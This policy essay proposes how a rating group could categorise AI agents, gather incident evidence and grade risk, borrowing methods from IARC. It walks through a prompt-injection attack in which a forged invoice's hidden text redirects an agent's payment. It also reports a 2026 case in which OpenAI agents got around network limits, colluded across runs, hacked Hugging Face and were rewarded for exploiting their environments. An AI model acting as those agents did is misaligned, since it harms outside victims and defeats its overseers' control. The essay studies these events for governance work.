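The EU's AI Act divides AI by use and by model. Its strictest rules for AI systems cover "high-risk" systems, which include safety components of certain regulated products and systems intended for any of eight areas, such as education or the administration of justice. Late in the negotiations, lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models. The strictest of these apply to models that pose systemic risk, and the Act uses the computing power used to train models as a rough guide for identifying them.

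Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, so Gardhouse and colleagues see the problem as one of "regulatory fit" rather than scope. An agent's risk depends on its tools, permissions and surroundings, and it can rise when a customer connects a new account months after release. The developer's duties may not change when this happens, because the agent's stated purpose and its model's training remain the same. The companies that supply an agent's tools often fall outside the Act's main categories.

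Sorting by use is difficult even without agents. Gardhouse and colleagues cite an expert study of 106 AI uses, in which nearly 40 percent did not fall clearly into any of the Act's risk categories. The study dates from March 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force, so the share may be lower under the final text. It is also unclear whether an agent that trains a company's staff counts as vocational training, which would make it high-risk. An agent that analyses leases could come under justice, another high-risk area, if the parties go to court and it starts doing something close to weighing evidence.

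The EU has begun to close these gaps. Under draft guidelines from May 2026, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider explicitly limits its purpose and excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant documents. A disclaimer alone isn't enough if such uses are feasible and foreseeable. The EU's voluntary code of practice also calls for developers of the most powerful models to test them with the tools an agent would use. Both steps weaken the criticism, but neither gives an agent a higher grade when it has more permissions.

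### What sets agents apart

Because agents act on their own, people have fewer chances to catch a mistake before it takes effect, and when agents pass work to one another, an error can spread and grow. Tests before release are also a weaker guide to how an agent will behave, because its behaviour depends on what it encounters while working. Responsibility is divided as well, because one company may train the model, another may build the agent, and a customer may set its permissions, while strangers write the web pages it reads. Some researchers doubt that agents are a distinct class of risk, but a group can rate them separately without settling that question.

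China's government already treats agents as a separate category. In May 2026 three agencies issued guidelines that define agents and promote their orderly development, Xinhua reported. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official traced privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control to agents' high autonomy and elevated permissions. The guidelines distinguish decisions only the user makes, decisions an agent makes with the user's authorisation, and decisions an agent makes autonomously, according to Hogan Lovells' *The Month in 5 Bytes* (2026). These categories are based on how an agent is designed, and an ordinary user could understand them.

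### Dimensions and grades

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe agents along four dimensions, each with grades from 0 to 5.

- Autonomy is the ability to act without outside direction. At grade 3 a system does most tasks alone but needs a person's input for critical decisions, and at grade 5 it needs no oversight at all.
- Efficacy, or range of action, is how far the system can change its surroundings and how much those surroundings matter.
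- Goal complexity runs from a single goal that the system pursues directly (grade 1) to many subgoals that it must balance and put in order (grade 4). A grade 5 system can also set goals of its own.
- Generality runs from one task, such as a single board game, to every kind of human mental work.

The efficacy grade combines the agent's impact (constrained, intermediate or comprehensive) with its environment (simulated, mediated or physical). In a mediated environment, people must carry out the system's suggestions. An agent with constrained impact in a simulated environment gets grade 1, and each step up in impact or environment adds one, so an agent with comprehensive impact in a physical environment gets grade 5. A system that can only observe gets 0 in any environment.

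Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave Waymo's self-driving car 4 for autonomy, 4 for efficacy, 4 for goal complexity and 2 for generality. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools 3, 3, 4 and 3, in the same order. The averages, 3.5 and 3.25, are almost the same, although one system drives people through traffic and the other works on a computer. A rating group should therefore publish all the grades instead of combining them into one number.

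The efficacy grid needs changes before a group could use it. An agent that transfers money online doesn't need a person to carry out its decision and doesn't touch any physical object, so none of the grid's three environments fits it well. The zero rating for systems that only observe is also too low, because a system that reads private mail can violate someone's privacy without changing anything. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the grid initial guidance and suggest adding the speed, scale and reversibility of an agent's actions; reversibility may matter most for payments.

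An inspector could more easily apply the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote for organisations that deploy agents. It separates an agent's action-space, meaning what it can reach and do, from its autonomy. An agent may be confined to a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment), or it may reach an organisation's internal systems or outside services. In each case, it may have read-only access or also be able to make changes. Human involvement has four levels: a person approves every action, approves every significant step, approves only the critical steps, or only observes.

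Staufer and colleagues also defined abstract properties in ways that can be checked. To enter their index, an agent had to make at least three tool calls (uses of outside software) without help and have permission to change things on a computer. They graded autonomy from level 1, where the user directs the work, to level 5, where the user only observes. Chat products mostly fell between levels 1 and 3, and browser agents at 4 or 5. Business agents were at 1 or 2 while staff designed them, but often between 3 and 5 once they were running. ChatGPT Agent ranged from 2 to 4 depending on how it was set up, so a group should grade a product's settings separately or, if it can't, grade the most powerful setting a customer can easily turn on.

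A group could set its own grades by writing each one as a question that an inspector can answer from a product's settings or a demonstration, such as whether the agent can change records outside the organisation, which actions wait for a person, or whether anyone can undo the result within a day. In the index, each annotator handled the same kinds of question for all 30 agents, and a colleague reviewed every answer. They resolved discrepancies in 37 of 1,350 fields, less than 3 percent. That is encouraging, but the annotators worked from public documents, and judgements about reversibility would probably cause more disagreement.

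Inspectors also need to see how people use the controls. Perplexity and Anthropic have both warned that users who face many confirmation prompts start approving them without scrutiny. An agent that formally waits for approval may then act almost as freely as one that doesn't.

### One model in three products

Suppose a household uses three products built on the same model to deal with a plumber's invoice. The first is a chat assistant. The user pastes in the invoice, reads the suggested reply and does everything else by hand. The second is a drafting agent that can read the user's mail and bank statements. It prepares a reply and a payment form but can't send either. The third is an agent logged in to the user's mailbox, bank and shopping accounts, with open access to the internet. When the user tells it to "sort out the bills", it writes to the plumber and pays the invoice.

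Suppose the invoice is a fake with hidden text telling the AI system to pay a different account. This attack, known as prompt injection, may work on the model in all three products. With the first two, the user has a chance to spot the strange account number before any money moves, but the third may send the money before the user looks.

| | Chat assistant | Drafting agent | Agent with the user's credentials |
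|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Same | Same | Same |
| Use | Household bills | Household bills | Household bills |
| What it can read | Text the user pastes in | Mail and bank statements | Mail, accounts and the open internet |
| What it can change | Nothing | Drafts only | Messages, payments and orders |
| Who completes the action | User | User | Agent |
| Autonomy (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale) | 2 | 3 | 4 |
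| Efficacy (same scale) | 2 | 2 | 3 or 4 |

The autonomy and efficacy grades are estimates guided by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's published profiles. Dividing by model or by use puts all three products in one category, and so does dividing by capability if testers examine the model alone. If they test the complete products, they will find differences, but those come from the tools and permissions. Only dividing by system design separates all three directly. Efficacy alone does not distinguish the chat assistant from the drafting agent, because they differ mainly in how much private information they can read.

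The drafting agent belongs in its own category only if it has no way to send anything. An agent that can open any web address may leak data by writing it into the address, even without a send button. Staufer and colleagues report that security researchers found that attacks through web addresses could extract data from services connected to Perplexity's Comet browser. The drafting agent in this example therefore has no open internet access.

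The third product is the example for the rest of the assessment. An agent that acts online with a user's credentials is an AI agent that:

- can log in to at least one of the user's accounts and take actions there that affect other people or the user's money;
- can read from and write to the open internet;
- plans and carries out several steps from a general instruction;
- does not need the user's approval for each action, though it may ask at critical points.

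The definition doesn't name a model, a company or a purpose, so a developer can't leave the category by changing any of them.

### How categories go wrong

A category can be so broad that it includes almost everything. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel collected seven definitions of an agent, and the oldest, from a 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it, including a thermostat. A single rating for all such agents would overstate the risk of thermostats and greatly understate the risk of software with access to a bank account.

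Developers may design products to fall outside narrow categories. If a category covered only systems that make at least three tool calls in a row, a company could avoid it by splitting the work between two agents that make two calls each. The group should grade the whole system, including any helper agents, regardless of how the company describes it. The index generally left out agents that only write code. It included Claude Code, even though Anthropic advertises it as a coding agent, because it can do general-purpose work through code.

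Even a good list can become outdated as new designs appear. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before companies widely used today's agents, and lawmakers had to add the rules for general-purpose AI during negotiations. Staufer and colleagues substantially revised their entry criteria after one year. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel observe that adding tools, memory or better reasoning can change an agent's profile even when the base model stays the same. They recommend regularly reassessing each deployment instead of setting a fixed rule for when an agent becomes a different agent.

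### Splitting, merging and retiring categories

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026), which draws on the work of the AI auditing company Eticas, splits a category when assessing it would take two different methods and merges two categories when auditors would always test them together. It classifies risks rather than technologies, so a rating group would have to adapt this rule. Two kinds of agent might go through the same tests but need different defences, for example if banks can reverse only one agent's payments.

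One workable rule is for a rating group to split a category when some of the technologies in it would clearly earn a different risk or preparedness rating, and an outsider can tell from visible features which new category a product belongs in. Without the second condition, companies could argue endlessly about where their products belong. The group can merge two categories if their ratings have matched for two reviews in a row and they rely on the same tests and defences. It has to merge categories occasionally, because each extra one leaves less time for the others.

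A rating group needs a category for new designs it has not yet studied. Galdon Clavell and colleagues label a category "emerging" until its definition is stable. They listed agentic AI as "emerging" at first, then as "established" in the next version. The group could use the same label, but it should immediately give each new design the provisional rating of the strictest existing category it resembles. Otherwise a developer could escape a bad rating for months by changing the product slightly.

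A group should retire a category when few people still use the technology, or when a better definition replaces it. Eticas keeps retired entries on record and redirects their old identifiers to the current ones, so that old audits still make sense. A rating group should do the same, and a replacement category should keep the old rating until it has its own. For instance, if banks began to hold every payment by an agent for 24 hours, the group might split agents that act with a user's credentials into those that can make instant payments and those that can't. Both would keep the old rating until the group had reviewed them separately.

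## Gathering evidence between reports

The products in an AI category can change every few weeks, so a rating group needs fresh evidence between its reviews. Others hold most of it. Developers have the results of their own tests, banks know which payments their customers dispute, and the first sign of an attack by an AI agent may appear in the victim's logs.

### Five kinds of evidence

| Evidence | Who holds it | How fast it arrives | How it misleads |
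|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluations | Developers, the testers they hire, government institutes | Often before release | Testers find only the skills they look for |
| Incident reports | Developers, victims, regulators | From a day to several months | They omit failures nobody noticed and all the runs that went well |
| Developers' disclosures | The developer | When the company chooses | The company decides what to include |
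| Use data | Developers, businesses that deploy AI, banks | Daily, if the holder shares it | It measures activity better than harm |
| Forecasts | Researchers and forecasting groups | Within days of a request | Nobody can check them until later |

Evaluations give the earliest warning, but users may later bring out more capabilities by giving a model new tools or extra training. Results are also hard to compare, because a test built for one company's model may not work on another's.

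Incident counts can mislead without data on use. If reports of wrong payments by AI agents double in six months while the number of payments triples, each payment has become a third less likely to go wrong, yet the count alone makes agents look twice as dangerous. Separate companies often hold the figures needed to calculate the error rate. According to The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, confidentiality clauses typically stop developers and the businesses that deploy their systems from seeing each other's data, so neither may be able to trace a failure to its cause.

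Companies' disclosures contain details that no outsider could find, but they can come late. Google's Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reported that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

Forecasts help mainly with planning. The interim version of the UK-led safety report projected in 2024 that, if trends continued, developers would train some models by the end of 2026 with 40 to 100 times the computing power of the largest published ones. A group could have used this projection to schedule a review, but not to predict which new skills the models would have.

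### A channel for dangerous capabilities

In June 2024, after interviewing 66 experts, a group of researchers proposed a five-step scheme called coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities. A dual-use capability, such as skill at finding flaws in software, can cause serious harm but may also help people defend themselves. The researchers adapted a practice from cybersecurity, where someone who discovers a flaw tells the people who can fix it before telling the public.

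1. A finder sees evidence that a model has a dangerous capability. Finders include the developer's own staff, hired testers, independent security researchers, government testers and whistleblowers.
2. The finder tells the developer and a coordinator, preferably a government office that can protect the finder legally. The report identifies the model and gives the test results, the safeguards in place and the computing power used in training. It leaves out the model's architecture, training data and training methods, which a competitor or thief could exploit.
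3. The coordinator judges how urgent the report is and sends it to the working group for that kind of threat. Every agency in the group gets it at once.
4. The working group checks whether the danger is real and plans a response with the companies and agencies that can reduce it. These defenders might repair software, tighten access to the model or improve the screening of DNA orders.
5. If the threat could kill hundreds of people or more, the coordinator's warning goes up to the President and the National Security Council.

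The researchers thought 15 staff and about $8 million a year could handle 100 to 1,000 reports annually, most of them from five to ten companies. They preferred to rank the reports with labels such as "track", "attend" and "act" rather than a score from 1 to 10, because cybersecurity's numerical score for software flaws had proved subjective and too focused on technical severity.

They suggested six working groups, with these lead agencies:

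| Threat | Proposed lead | Some other members |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Department of Homeland Security | Departments of Energy, State, Commerce and Defense |
| Biological weapons | Department of Health and Human Services | Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, National Institutes of Health |
| Attacks on computer systems | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Departments of Energy and the Treasury |
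| Nuclear and radiological weapons | National Nuclear Security Administration | Departments of Homeland Security, State and Commerce |
| Deception and political manipulation | CISA | Federal Election Commission, FBI, Federal Trade Commission |
| Model autonomy | A team in the coordinator's office | Department of the Treasury |

Model autonomy covers a model's ability to plan long-term, copy itself and acquire money without human direction. It is the threat most closely related to AI agents, and the only one for which the researchers could find no existing agency to take the lead.

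In one of their two worked scenarios, staff at an AI company discover partway through training a model that it has become much better at finding and exploiting weaknesses in the computers that run critical infrastructure. The company tells the coordinator, and the coordinator alerts CISA, which repeats the evaluation, finds the result alarming and informs the National Security Council. Meanwhile, the company strengthens its security and restricts the model's release. Over the following year, agencies and the company use the model to find weaknesses across several industries and repair them. When a hostile country builds an equally capable model a year later, its attacks achieve very little.

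The scenario ends well only if the company notices the jump in ability and nobody else matches it for a year. Several of the experts also warned that dangerous skills may grow in small steps, none alarming enough to report. The working groups would therefore have to follow gradual progress as well as emergencies.

Secrecy would also be difficult for a public rating group, because coordinated disclosure gives defenders time by keeping a capability quiet, while the group exists to publish. The group could receive reports in confidence and publish its reasons once defenders had finished preparing, but attackers might learn where to look from a sudden, unexplained change in a rating. The group and the coordinator would need to agree in advance on rules for such cases.

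The American institutions in this plan have changed substantially since 2024. An executive order by President Biden then required developers of the most powerful models to report certain test results to the Commerce Department, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The department's AI Safety Institute was supposed to supply much of the testing expertise. In June 2025, the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The proposed group on deception lost two of its planned members before anyone could convene it. The State Department's Global Engagement Center closed in December 2024, and the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025.

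In 2026, the US government rebuilt part of the channel through voluntary reviews before release and a White House task force that asks companies for incident reports. Fischer and Presta noted that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising four layers of controls and audits. None of these steps creates a permanent coordinator.

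### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. The agents were undergoing cybersecurity training and tests, and no person directed their individual steps. They got around limits on their network access, communicated across runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and attacked Hugging Face to obtain the answers to their task. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems. Jackson and Ford (2026) reported in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that about 1,200 agents worked together and some 700 joined the attack. About 95 percent of them ran on a research model that OpenAI had not released.

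In *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, Sabin (2026) described the warnings OpenAI missed and the order in which information came out, as did Jackson and Ford.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using an unapproved message board, and agents going online without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm, but staff on call let the test continue |
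| 5 July | An outage on the message board leads OpenAI to declare a security incident |
| 11 July | The agents break into Hugging Face |
| About 18 July | OpenAI works out what has happened |
| 21 July | Axios reports OpenAI's statement that its model caused the breach |
| 6 August | OpenAI gives further details at Black Hat, a security conference |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and outside investigators publish theirs |
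| 21 September | The UN's scientific panel on AI publishes a brief on the incident |

OpenAI had its first evidence about six weeks before the attack, while outsiders had none for about eight weeks. The company acknowledged that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. If companies had a duty to report near misses, a rating group might have learned of the May observation while there was still time to act. That would not have guaranteed a better decision, since OpenAI's staff knew far more than the group would have and still let the test run.

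In the weeks after the breach, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests, according to Sabin. OpenAI later learned that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal belonging to Australia's Medicare system. It waited a month to tell the Australian government and then wrote to a general public inbox, for which it has apologised. A group that counted public incidents would have seen a sharp rise in a few months, partly because companies had become more open about them. The group should therefore log the date each incident happened, the date the company noticed it, and the date the group found out.

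OpenAI did let outsiders investigate. Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR, which tests AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had six days to analyze well over a thousand long transcripts. They could not read them all, so they gave much of the work to OpenAI's Sol model, which had been involved in the incident. Perrigo (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that they used an estimated $400,000 in OpenAI credits and warned that relying on AI could weaken the investigation.

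OpenAI also chose the investigators and set the limits of their inquiry. They could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, although the activity had begun weeks earlier and continued afterwards. They had no access to the unreleased model that ran most of the agents. OpenAI gave them much fuller data only near the end, and Greenblatt wrote that their understanding of the affair "shifted greatly" as a result. Jackson and Ford credited the company with inviting respected researchers but objected that it would have the same control over the next investigation.

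Their report is still the best outside evidence on the incident, but a rating group should treat it as a partial account by capable people. Before the next incident, the group would want the right to choose the investigators, access to the model and its complete logs, and money for computing that doesn't come from the company under investigation. Logs may also become less informative. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*).

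### What the UN panel concluded

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* two months after OpenAI's public statement. The assessment drew on disclosures by both companies, the METR investigation and wider research. Two months is quick for a UN body, and the panel could work that fast because others had already collected the facts.

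The panel defined loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Its co-chair Bengio named three conditions that could lead to this: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows the system to do so. He said all three had occurred together in a real system that summer.

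The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gave two interpretations of the incident in its press release. The "default interpretation" was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards were falling behind capabilities. The panel was more worried that current training methods might lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Safeguards designed today might then fail against agents that can understand them and plan around them, so stopping the agents this time did not guarantee that people could control more capable ones.

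The panel also found that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. This is one of the strongest arguments for an international group that collects reports. The brief describes how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity handle similar problems but, in keeping with the panel's mandate, makes no recommendations.

The panel declined to estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control, and added that this uncertainty was no evidence that the systems would stay controllable. Declining was sound, because one well-documented incident and a few others can't support an estimate for an outcome that has never happened. A rating group could instead estimate something narrower that the evidence might support, such as how often agents leave their permitted environment during a developer's tests. The outside investigators counted about 1,200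 agents that took part in this case, and OpenAI could supply the total number it ran.

### Misaligned agents or careless companies

The sharpest criticism of the brief came from Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), who had questioned the panel's independence in July. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, they objected to the panel's choice of case, its framing of that case, its treatment of liability and its lack of openness.

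They asked why the panel had begun with this incident and why it had treated it as a problem of AI agents. They thought this assumed that something new had gone wrong, when the incident might have been an ordinary failure of secure design and oversight that happened to involve an agent. The amount of evidence is a reasonable justification for starting with this incident, since few AI incidents have produced accounts from the company responsible, the victim and outside investigators. But a well-documented case isn't necessarily typical, and the panel could have avoided some suspicion by explaining its choice.

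Tucker and colleagues disputed the framing. They argued that the system did what OpenAI built it to do, because the company gave agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate options and enforced its rules weakly, which made harmful shortcuts the logical route. In their view, calling this misalignment moves the blame from the people who ran the test to the model. They also objected to passages that describe agents as willingly making sacrifices for the group, on the grounds that a model's written reasoning shows only which words are plausible in context.

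The brief contains partial answers to both complaints. The panel wrote that words such as "goal" and "cheat" were shorthand for observable behaviour and did not imply humanlike minds. It traced that behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". It also wrote that neither alignment nor technical controls are known to work perfectly and called for several layers of defence. The critics replied that most of the text still deals with alignment and technical controls, and that the disclaimer about wording doesn't excuse the language in the rest of the brief.

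OpenAI's explanation has moved closer to the panel's. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it had first seen the breach mainly as a security issue and later concluded that models had turned to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. This account should carry limited weight, since a company has an interest in describing its failure as a scientific puzzle. The evidence from training is more useful. OpenAI found that some models had received rewards after exploiting their surroundings instead of using the intended tools, which can reinforce that behaviour. In one example, Sabin reported, an agent copied the answer to its task and earned full credit.

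That evidence supports both sides. OpenAI designed the rewards, so the company was responsible, but the behavior may persist in a model after engineers have repaired the test environment. Outside investigators need access to the model to find out whether it would behave the same way in a more secure environment. Until they have that access, a rating group should record weak security and rewards for misconduct as separate causes, since a company may fix one and neglect the other.

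The panel called civil liability one established way of making those responsible for unsafe activity bear some of its costs. It listed difficulties over causation, reasonable care and losses too large for one firm to cover, and suggested that insurers could encourage caution. Tucker and colleagues thought the panel gave far too little weight to a proven remedy. They argued that corporate misconduct already justifies action, without relying on a disputed theory of catastrophe.

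Existing law is a weaker tool than they suggest, though they are right that governments needn't wait for agreement about catastrophe. The main US anti-hacking law requires proof of intent, and Fischer and Presta wrote that no clear responsible party can be identified when AI systems act by themselves. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) proposed three legal changes to make companies answer for their systems' conduct. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) found that essential gaps remain, above all for model developers. In early 2025, the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive that would have made it easier for injured people to prove that an AI system caused their loss.

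Legal action can produce evidence even if the company escapes liability. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and other state attorneys general asked the company to preserve internal documents. A rating group should follow such cases because prosecutors can demand records that a company would not volunteer.

The complaint about openness follows on from what Tucker and colleagues wrote about the preliminary report. The panel has followed one good practice by publishing the brief as a numbered version and promising to keep earlier versions available. Readers will be able to see what changes, but not how the members chose the case or weighed the evidence.

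### What companies have to report

Most existing rules didn't cover the Hugging Face breach. No US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its agents have broken out of a test. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but officials there said this breach didn't meet the threshold. From the start of 2027, New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours, but they define a reportable incident in essentially the same way as California, so the shorter deadline won't make breaches like this one reportable.

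The EU requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. It is unclear whether the company had to report the breach. It caused no deaths, injuries or disruption of critical infrastructure, and the Commission's guidance, which counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, isn't binding. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that the rules also may not cover a model that OpenAI used only internally.

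GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, proposes to close these gaps. Governments would require reports of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use. Serious cases would lead to an independent investigation, and developers would have to preserve specified data, plan repairs and show that they had made them. The brief also recommends trying out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. A company that expects every report to start a prosecution will report as little as it can.

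As part of its work on a common vocabulary, the OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, and an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to harm. This meaning of "hazard" is narrower than the usual one and closer to a near miss. In February 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria for describing an incident. It also runs a public monitor that collects cases from news coverage in many countries, so the monitor could not have recorded the Hugging Face case until journalists had learned of it.

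In December 2025, 36 experts from 12 countries met in London for a closed session at the Athens Roundtable, an annual conference on AI and the rule of law. A preparatory workshop with the OECD's network of experts had taken place in November. The Future Society's report on the session records ideas that gained notable support, but does not represent a consensus.

Participants disagreed about what counts as an incident. Some definitions require proven damage, while others include near misses. Definitions also differ on whether to include deliberate misuse, such as fraud with a deepfake, or only accidents and malfunctions. It was also unclear whether an incident system should cover slow, widespread effects such as job losses. These choices determine what a rating group sees. The warnings at OpenAI in May and June, for example, would not have counted under a definition that requires damage.

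The experts also concluded that incidents become known too late, mostly through journalism, social media and lawsuits. They suggested national incident databases, like the one India has announced, shared international databases, and protection for whistleblowers who report harms that haven't yet happened. They doubted that faster reporting would achieve much by itself, because regulators often lack the expertise to interpret a report or the authority to act on it. Investigators often can't establish which AI system was involved or where else it is in use.

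In the Athens report, participants favoured compulsory reports for severe incidents and voluntary channels for near misses, to avoid flooding regulators, whereas GovAI wants near-miss reports to be compulsory too. GovAI has the better case for the handful of companies that build frontier models, because an office could handle reports from so few companies, and the 2026 incidents showed how long they may wait when reporting is voluntary. A voluntary channel is more realistic for the thousands of businesses that only use AI agents.

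Even GovAI's system would miss much of the harm from agents that act online with a user's credentials. If such an agent pays a forged invoice from a plumber, the loss may be a few hundred dollars, and the developer may never hear of it because the customer complains to the bank. A rating group would therefore need a standing agreement with banks and payment companies to learn how many payments agents made, how many of those payments customers disputed, and how much of the money the banks recovered.

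## Rating the risk of each technology

A standing group has to turn its evidence about an AI technology into a rating. Two health agencies have long experience of similar work. Since the 1970s, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, has sorted substances and exposures by how strong the evidence is that they cause cancer. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) gives numerical scores to animal influenza viruses that might start a pandemic. CDC's procedure is better for comparing dangers, while IARC's is better for establishing whether a danger exists.

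### How IARC classifies causes of cancer

About every five years, IARC asks scientists, government agencies and the public to suggest what it should review. An advisory group ranks the nominations, and IARC's staff choose from the ranked list. They look for things that people encounter in daily life or at work and that researchers have some reason to suspect of causing cancer. They can also add an urgent case that the advisory group didn't foresee.

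A separate working group then reviews each batch. Under the rules in IARC (2019), its members must know the subject or the research methods and have no conflict of interest. Most have published on the substances they review. An expert with a conflict can attend as an "invited specialist", who may join the discussion but can't write about the cancer data or take part in the classification. Companies and campaign groups can send observers. IARC publishes everyone's name and declared interests about two months before the meeting, so that outsiders can point out anything missing.

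The members write draft reviews in advance and then meet in Lyon for about eight days. Subgroups cover exposure, cancer in humans, cancer in laboratory animals, and mechanisms (how a substance might turn a healthy cell into a cancerous one). No one may lead the discussion of a study they took part in. The whole group then revises the subgroups' conclusions and agrees on a classification by consensus, meaning broad agreement. The chair can poll the members when consensus is in doubt. A summary appears within about a month of the meeting, and the full volume after about nine months.

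The members first grade the human, animal and mechanistic evidence separately. Human evidence is "sufficient" if they consider a causal link established, and "limited" if a link is credible but they can't rule out chance or bias. Animal evidence is usually sufficient if tumours increase in two species, or in two independent studies of one species. The members then combine the grades using fixed rules.

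| Group | Meaning | Usual grounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carcinogenic to humans | Sufficient human evidence, or sufficient animal evidence plus strong evidence of a cancer mechanism in exposed people |
| 2A | Probably carcinogenic | At least two of these: limited human evidence, sufficient animal evidence, strong mechanistic evidence. At least one must involve people or human cells |
| 2B | Possibly carcinogenic | Only one of the same three |
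| 3 | Not classifiable | Anything that fits no other group |

There are exceptions. A substance can enter Group 2A because it closely resembles one already in Group 1 or 2A. Another can fall to Group 3 despite causing tumours in animals, if strong evidence shows that the mechanism doesn't operate in people. Group 3 often means that nobody has done enough research, and a substance placed there isn't necessarily safe.

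By January 2018, IARC had completed 1,003 classifications. According to IARC (2018), 120 were in Group 1, 380 in Groups 2A and 2B, and 502 in Group 3. IARC had judged only one substance probably not carcinogenic and placed it in Group 4, which the current rules no longer include.

IARC's groups rank hazards by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer, not by how dangerous they are. Tobacco, plutonium and processed meat are all in Group 1, although they cause very different numbers of cancers at the doses people receive. IARC leaves it to national regulators and other international bodies to estimate risk, which means working out how much of a substance people take in and how many cancers that amount causes.

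This method would help little with the earlier example of an AI agent that acts online with a user's credentials. Such an agent can clearly send money to a criminal, so it would go into Group 1 for financial loss, but a bank would learn nothing about how often that happens. The method is more useful where experts dispute whether a danger exists at all, as they do over agents that might adopt their own goals. A working group could separately grade the evidence from laboratory tests, real incidents and studies of models' internal workings, and decide in advance which combination of grades justifies a rating of "probable".

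### The glyphosate dispute

In March 2015, IARC classified glyphosate, the world's most widely used weed killer, in Group 2A. IARC (2015) cited limited evidence that it causes non-Hodgkin lymphoma in people who work with it, sufficient evidence that it causes cancer in animals, and strong evidence that it damages DNA. Eight months later, the European Food Safety Authority concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to damage DNA or cause cancer in people. According to EFSA (2015), all but one of the experts from EU member states agreed that neither the human nor the animal data showed a causal link between glyphosate and cancer.

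EFSA and IARC disagreed partly about what to rate. EFSA assessed glyphosate alone, because EU countries assess each finished weed killer separately. IARC also reviewed studies of the mixtures that farmers spray. EFSA thought other ingredients in those mixtures probably explained the DNA damage found in the studies. IARC replied that the evidence of DNA damage was equally strong for pure glyphosate, and that its animal evidence also came from the pure substance.

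The two bodies also used different studies. IARC accepts only data that outsiders can examine, while EFSA also considered unpublished studies that companies had submitted under EU law. EFSA could therefore say it had considered more evidence, and IARC could say that anyone could check the evidence it used.

EFSA and IARC disagreed even about the animal studies they both had. EFSA found no significant increase in tumours in any treated group across nine long-term rat studies, whereas IARC considered the effects in two of them significant. They also disagreed about two studies of mice. IARC gave weight to trend tests, which check whether tumours become more common as the dose rises. A trend can be significant even if no single group of mice has significantly more tumours than the untreated animals. EFSA considered effects at high doses unreliable because poisoning an animal may itself cause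 tumours. IARC answered that the cancers had appeared without signs of poisoning and that some were very rare.

IARC and EFSA, both competent bodies, gave opposite answers to much the same question about glyphosate's hazard. EFSA denied the hazard, and its director, Bernhard Url, called IARC's work a "first screening assessment" and EFSA's a "more comprehensive hazard assessment", according to FoodIngredientsFirst's *EFSA defends conclusion to its assessment of glyphosate safety*. People often explain the dispute by saying that IARC rates hazard and EFSA rates risk. This is partly true, since EFSA also set a daily intake it considered acceptable, 35 milligrams for a person weighing 70 kilograms.

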